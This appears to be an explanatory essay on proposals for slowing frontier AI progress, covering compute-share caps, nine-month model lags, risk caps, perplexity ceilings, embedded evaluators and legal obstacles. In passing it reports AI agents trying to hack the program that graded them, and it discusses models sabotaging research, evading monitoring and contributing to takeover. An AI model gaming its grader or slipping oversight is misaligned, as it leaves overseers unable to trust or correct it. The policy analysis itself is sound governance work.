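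Input limits and speed limits do not require a government to judge whether a model is safe, so people who oppose safety regulation could still support them to give defenders and legislatures time to react. Leicht suggests that even techno-optimists might support them, because AI that gets too far ahead of institutions could provoke a much harsher crackdown. He expects politicians to try to slow AI soon anyway. If nobody has worked out a good method by then, he thinks they will use a blunt one, such as shutting down a company or banning new models.

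### Rationing capability research

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four rules that the United States could impose on its own companies. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to run finished models for customers. Inspectors would have to confirm that companies used none of it to train or improve models. But researchers could still develop better training methods and collect data from customers' conversations to use once the pause ended. The Project regards a pause as a stopgap until the government can enforce rules that let training resume.

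One possible speed limit sets minimum shares of each company's compute, for example 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Auditors would check how each company used its chips, but they wouldn't have to decide which research was about safety, because the company would publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share and so could not easily hide valuable capability research there. However, some research improves both safety and capability, and publishing it would help every competitor, including foreign ones.

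A fixed share also becomes a weaker limit as compute grows. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the example of a company that uses 66% of its compute for capability research. Cutting that share to 5% would leave capability research with about a thirteenth of its original compute. But if the company's total compute doubled every six months, capability research would regain its original compute after 22 months. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capability regularly and adjust the minimum shares accordingly.

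In Dean and Larsen's example, the company cuts capability research to 20% and raises the share for customers to 51%. In the blog version of the proposal (2026), Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to prepare something more durable.

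To make such a cap enforceable, companies would log every job on their chips, including who ran it, how long it ran, and what code and data it used. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and an outside auditor would check the result. Perhaps every two weeks, each company would publish the share of its compute that went to each category. It would also describe about 30 projects it had classified as non-capability work, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they used.

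If a tenth of the compute in that category is going to capability research, the chance that at least one of the 30 sampled projects shows it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance of detection is 45% with one sample, but 97% with six samples over three months. These odds assume that the descriptions are honest and that auditors can recognise capability research.

A company could also do forbidden work on chips outside its own data centres, where its logs would not record it. Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a company under strong pressure to cheat, but they believe stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap might be using 21%. In Gan's model, where research speed rises with the square root of compute, this company would advance at 56% of its unrestricted speed instead of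 48%, so the cap would still achieve most of its purpose.

A limit on the size of individual training runs could miss models that advance the frontier, though it might seem easier to set. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included models that advanced the frontier, which a limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have stopped.

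### Keeping the newest models out of research

The AI Futures Project's third option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This targets recursive self-improvement directly. It would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait works similarly but is about a twentieth as long.

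A lag usefully slows research more when progress is faster. If the best models gain 12 points a year on some capability index, a nine-month lag leaves researchers with a model 9 points behind the best. At 24 points a year, the gap is 18 points.

Inspectors would need to know which model each research task used and when that model finished training. The training date is hard to determine, because a company could keep adjusting an old model until it was as good as a new one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, the forum users elifland and romeo (2026) suggest closing this loophole by requiring that a research model be no more capable than the best model the company had trained by a given number of months earlier.

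They also consider a *freeze*, which bars any model above a fixed capability level from being used for AI research. They think a cap on research compute is about as good as a lag or a freeze, or slightly better, but they would ideally combine the cap with one of the other two. The cap would slow research immediately, and the lag or freeze would matter more in the long run.

A new model could still influence research indirectly, for example by producing training data for its successor. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that enforcing almost any input limit, including a lag, requires audited records of how a company uses its compute. Otherwise the company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

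### Predictable delay or predictable risk

The Project's fourth option limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap it, for example at 1% a month. Even this cap would allow substantial risk over time. A company that stayed at the cap for a year would have an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chance that at least one of three such companies did so would be 30%.

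A risk cap would let companies find the cheapest way to be safe. For instance, they might agree to use AI methods that are ten times less efficient but safer, to lower each company's assessed risk. A company with strong evidence of safety could also advance quickly. The Project thinks this would be the best of its four rules if competent people ran it.

But no instrument measures the risk of catastrophe. Assessors would have to judge it from tests, safety plans and what they knew of the company's research. A company could withhold bad news or look for lenient assessors, and even honest assessors might disagree widely. The Project admits that such a subjective rule would be more vulnerable than the others to an incompetent or malicious government.

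Fixing the share of compute that goes to capability research makes the length of a delay fairly predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. The speed of capability research depends on how much compute it gets, so a company will reach a given capability at about the same date whether or not safety research succeeds. The safety of its models by then depends on what safety researchers have discovered.

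Under a risk cap, the company has to wait until its safety methods are good enough, however long that takes. In Gan's simulations, a cap that causes a 12-month delay at the assumed productivity of safety research causes a 25-month delay at half that productivity and a 52-month delay at a quarter. Fixed shares cause the same delay at all three levels. Gan compares this to the choice between controlling a price and controlling a quantity. A pollution tax sets the price of polluting but leaves the amount uncertain, while a quota does the reverse.

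A government that fears being overtaken will prefer a predictable delay. Someone who thinks the world could not recover from a single catastrophe has reason to prefer predictable risk, but a risk cap limits only the risk assessors report. If the true risk is three times their estimate, three companies at the cap create a 67% yearly chance of catastrophe instead of 30%. Until assessors can show their estimates are accurate, limits on compute seem the safer place to start, because auditors can at least count chips.

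### A ceiling on pretraining

Input limits restrict what goes into AI research, but capability also rises when researchers find better methods. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed limiting capability itself. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text). They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for reading models' written reasoning, and they would then set the next limit. Each limit would be what Leicht calls a safety gate.

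Perplexity falls when a company uses more compute or uses the same compute more efficiently. A limit on compute alone would miss gains in efficiency. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who for this reason thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea for OpenAI on 30 November. Constantin reports that their essay sets out two principles: limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

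Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect. Altman and Brockman didn't either, and they did not say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules. In an interview published in December, Pachocki said "We must establish a stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

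The missing number matters a great deal. Moving the limit by 0.02 in loss (the logarithm of perplexity) would change the date OpenAI reached it by about seven weeks at the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, and by almost eleven months at the rate of earlier years. So developers could agree on a limit and still have very little idea how long it would hold them back.

They would also need a common scale. Each company now measures loss on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit than they were. This is probably the easiest problem to solve. An outside body could give every model the same secret text and measure loss per character instead of per token. Larsen,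 Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, believe a reasonable third party could build a shared test without much trouble.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He shares the aim of keeping recursive self-improvement under human oversight, but he named three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's capability index.

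| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning made o1 far more capable. A loss limit of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

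Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the number, for example by how they organise training or format the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to every correct token containing a Z.

In a version that is harder to notice, a company could train its model to give a one-in-a-million probability to a token that makes up one in every 200 tokens in the test. The negative natural logarithm of one in a million is 13.8, so this would add almost 0.07 to the average loss. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would appear to have a loss of about 0.76.

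Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by giving a model a little extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Auditors and companies could also disagree in good faith. For example, a company might train its models to predict several tokens at once because this works better, and auditors would then have to decide whether the old test still applied.

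Kaplan also worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it can reward cheating. Amodei mentions that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack into the program that graded them. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may be good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That AI could then help build even smarter AIs despite the cap.

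Lorica points out that a cap would also leave companies free to look for better pretraining methods and save them for later. Larsen and colleagues respond that nearly every way of slowing AI leaves something in reserve. A cap on research compute leaves chips that a company could switch back to research, and a lag on research models leaves better models unused. Larsen and colleagues would restrict the discovery of new pretraining methods as well as their use, but limits on discovery would be much harder to check.

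They still think a perplexity limit would do more good than harm if someone independent ruled on disputes. The limit would miss the effects of later training, which they think makes it incomplete but not harmful. This seems right if reinforcement learning continues at its usual pace. Ivanov's study of open models suggests that progress at a fixed loss might then be about half as fast as usual. But if companies moved most of their effort into reinforcement learning, they could recover some of the lost speed in a riskier way, so a limit on pretraining needs to be paired with a limit on later training.

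Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Including evasion is especially sensible because Pachocki's proposal depends on whether people can still monitor the models.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives outsiders figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. A rule that uses several measures is harder to game, because a company has to manipulate all of them at once, but it can also be harder to tell when the company has exceeded the limit unless the rule states in advance what happens when the measures disagree.

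### A limit that changes with the evidence

A fixed limit could soon be too strict or too loose, because nobody knows how dangerous future models will be. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) therefore favour a speed limit that adapts as evidence arrives. According to Gan, they show that no other rule protects better against the worst case when a regulator cannot predict how people will learn about a technology's dangers. A regulator who cares about the worst case wants a rule that does tolerably well whether the evidence comes early or late, gradually or all at once.

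An invented example shows why adapting can help. Suppose a regulator is setting the pace of AI progress for the next five years. Each year of fast progress causes a loss of 10 units if fast progress turns out to be dangerous, and each year of slow progress causes a loss of 2 units if fast progress would have been safe.

| Rule | Cost if fast progress is safe | Cost if it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
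| Slow for five years | 10 | 0 |
| Fast for five years | 0 | 50 |
| Start slow, speed up when evidence shows it is safe | 2 if the evidence takes a year, 8 if it takes four | 0 |
| Start fast, slow down when evidence shows danger | 0 | 10 if the evidence takes a year, 40 if it takes four |

If the evidence is right, starting slow and adapting never leads to a greater loss than staying slow, however long the evidence takes to arrive. If false reassurance leads the regulator to speed up after one year when progress is dangerous, the loss is 40. Companies have an interest in reassuring the regulator, so it should probably demand stronger evidence to loosen a limit than to tighten one.

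The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy group, would let automated AI research move quickly at first. It would specify in advance which kinds of this research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources into applying existing AI, making models safer or making society more resilient. This approach avoids slowing research that turns out to be harmless, but it relies on early warning signs and would fail if the first clear sign of danger were itself a catastrophe.

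Regulators who want to limit the speed of progress also need to measure it over a long enough period. Suppose they allow 10 index points a year, and each score could be 2 points too high or too low. The difference between two scores could then be wrong by as much as 4 points, which is more than the 2.5 points allowed in a quarter. A quarterly check would therefore often flag companies that had stayed within the limit and miss others that had broken it. A yearly check would be more reliable, but a violation in January could go unnoticed for almost a year.

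### Inspectors inside the companies

Public information arrives too late for most of these rules. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's figures include three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model, so anyone who tested only public models would have missed that progress.

Amodei's three-step plan therefore begins with *embedded evaluators*, outside experts, from groups such as METR, who have continuous access to a company much as its employees do. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step in September without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei wants governments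 to require it of them. Anthropic says its evaluators will come from several organisations and will see about as much as its internal risk staff do.

Such access is of little use if a company can withdraw it. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's proposal objected that a company might cooperate while the findings were easy to act on, then restrict the evaluators once an audit threatened to delay training. They contrasted this with banking, where the law gives examiners a right of entry. Anthropic's voluntary commitment lets evaluators learn the job and show what they can find, but only a legal right of access would make their oversight dependable when a company most wanted to avoid it.

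### Agreements and the law

In the second step of Amodei's plan, AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. He does not think the steps have to happen strictly in this order.

Companies can't simply sign the second kind of agreement, because competition law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court rejected this defence. A court might also reject a safety defence from AI companies that agreed to delay their models.

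A company is free to adopt a limit on its own, and Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that developers could adopt individually. But each company would want some assurance that the others were doing the same, and the more assurances they exchanged, the more their separate decisions would look like an agreement. A law setting the limit would remove most of this difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with its rivals.

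The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. One commenter on its proposal replied that no existing law clearly allows this. The Defense Production Act, for example, is meant to increase production, so a government that used it to restrict data centres would probably face a court challenge. The commenter estimated that passing a new law and writing its detailed regulations would take four to six years.

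That may be too pessimistic for an emergency. The same commenter said Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened corporate accounting rules, about eight months after the energy company Enron collapsed. The government's order to withdraw Anthropic's models in June took effect much faster, although it restricted access to the models, not their development. Legislators can act quickly after a disaster, but they will do it better with a bill already drafted, so the commenter thought anyone preparing to slow AI should start by getting one written.
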